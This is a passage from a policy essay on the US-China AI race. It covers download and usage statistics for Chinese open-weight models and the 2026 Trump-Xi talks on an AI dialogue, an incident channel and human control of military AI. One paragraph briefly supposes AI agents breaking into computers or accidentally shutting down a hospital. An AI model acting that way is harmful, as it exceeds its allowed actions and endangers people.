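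Those percentages show how two American companies use their computers, not the quality of anyone's data. China may have an advantage in data from manufacturing and other specific industries, as Kwan Yee Ng suggested. That advantage would help China make better robots and industrial software, and it would matter most to people who define winning by adoption.

Qian thinks that people in this debate often mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the general picture, but the arguments about use are harder for her to dismiss because Chinese open-weight models already have many users. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, Stanford researchers found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, against 15.8 per cent for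 Americans. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new models adapted from existing ones were built on Chinese models.

Mint reports that in May 2026 customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used the top American and Chinese laboratories' models about equally. In June their use of the American models rose by two-thirds, while their use of the Chinese models tripled. If use was exactly equal in May, customers used the Chinese models about 1.8 times as much as the American ones in June.

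Both counts exaggerate China's position. Hugging Face's figures leave out most leading American models because they are not available to download. The marketplace figures miss many large customers, who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Speakers quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* doubted that openness alone would make China the leader, because American companies have far more computing power and may be keeping their best work private.

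Even if Chinese models were much more widely used than American ones, that would be a weak argument against slowing down. The Manhattan Institute concludes that customers choose Chinese models mainly for their price. A customer who chooses a cheap open model today could more easily be won back with a cheaper American model than with a more powerful one.

Qian thinks these beliefs persist because people are anxious about losing and overreact to evidence that confirms their anxiety. That may be true of many people, but her evidence is mostly the weakness of their arguments and what she heard in conversation. Some people have a reason other than anxiety to want an unlimited lead. The economics newsletter Noahpinion considers the possibility that whoever has the best AI models could hack anyone defending with a weaker one. If so, a small lead could change the balance of power, and it would be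 hard to say how much of a lead was safe to give up.

Amodei's position illustrates the problem, even though he does not share Trump's opposition to a slowdown. He wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace AI development. But slowing down reduces that lead, and he hasn't said how large it must be before democracies can give some of it up. Jake Sullivan didn't set a sufficient lead for chips in 2022 either.

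### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump expected little from the summit itself. On 24 September he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China felt the same way (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

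The two governments nevertheless agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still used "artificial intelligence".

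Neither government explained what would count as an incident, but specialists suggested some examples in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, but both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such events. Kyle Chan gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, is less hopeful about how China would use the channel. In *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she suggests that after a serious incident Beijing might close itself off, as it did with COVID-19, instead of sharing what had happened.

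American officials limited the agreement from the start. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted Americans to have "no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The rule on remote access came out six days later, and China objected to it.

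When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent gave a more specific account on American television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that a human should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

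This agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (roughly, "An algorithm must not decide over life and death") points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer commitment that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

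Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not regulations that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". This was a change from two months earlier, when he had wanted to leave AI exactly as it was.

His language about the race did not change. In September he had written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and in November, while announcing the guardrails, he said that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent was just as consistent. In June, in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he said he wanted to be sure that America kept its lead, and after Shenzhen he said, "We must stay ahead." Frudd reports that when an interviewer asked how the agreement on military AI fitted with winning the race, Bessent replied that these were "two very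 different" matters.

He could keep them apart because neither country has yet agreed to anything that would force it to choose between cooperating and staying ahead. A hotline costs very little, and exchanging testing methods is unlikely to delay a model by much. Requiring human approval of military decisions could slow a country's forces in a war, and Defense Secretary Hegseth has argued that the faster side wins. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

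The administration's domestic safety measures are also tied to the race. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that companies that had signed September's voluntary safety accord met officials in early December and promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In October, Trump had created a federal unit to coordinate AI policy. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) (roughly, "Who will watch over artificial intelligence?") describes the unit's task as keeping America the world leader in AI.

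### How much the real rivalry explains

The United States and China were rivals before most officials thought about AI. A speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traces the present American view of China to Trump's first term, when officials concluded that only China had the military, economic, diplomatic and technological strength to displace the United States as the world's most influential country. Biden kept that view and called China America's most consequential competitor in his 2022 national security strategy. On this account, people talk about an AI race because AI matters to an existing rivalry, and they will keep doing so as long as the rivalry lasts.

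Rivals often cooperate against dangers they share, and this explains the talks of 2026 better than any habit of reasoning does. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles. Chinese observers expected the rivalry with the United States to continue after the Shenzhen meeting too. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called it the friendliest Trump-Xi meeting of the year, but said it would not change America's decision to compete with China.

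Real rivalry also explains why R1 and K3 received so much attention. They were good models from a competing country, and officials would have been careless to ignore them. But rivalry can't explain why people drew opposite conclusions about export controls from the same model, or why Sacks took that model as evidence against an American executive order. Their existing policies and interests explain these reactions better.

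The rivalry also does not determine what winning means. China was America's main competitor under both Biden and Trump, but the goal shifted from AGI towards market share when officials with different beliefs about AGI took over. Nvidia's interest in selling chips gave it a reason to promote market share as the goal, though Lutnick and Sacks may have believed in that goal anyway.

Rivalry with China only partly explains the demand for an ever larger lead. A government facing a capable rival has good reason to want a margin for error, especially if a slightly better model could break into its computers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But governments can overestimate a real rival, as the missile gap showed. Trump and Bessent both thought America was well ahead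 but still worried about falling behind, which suggests that concern about China's progress was not the main cause.
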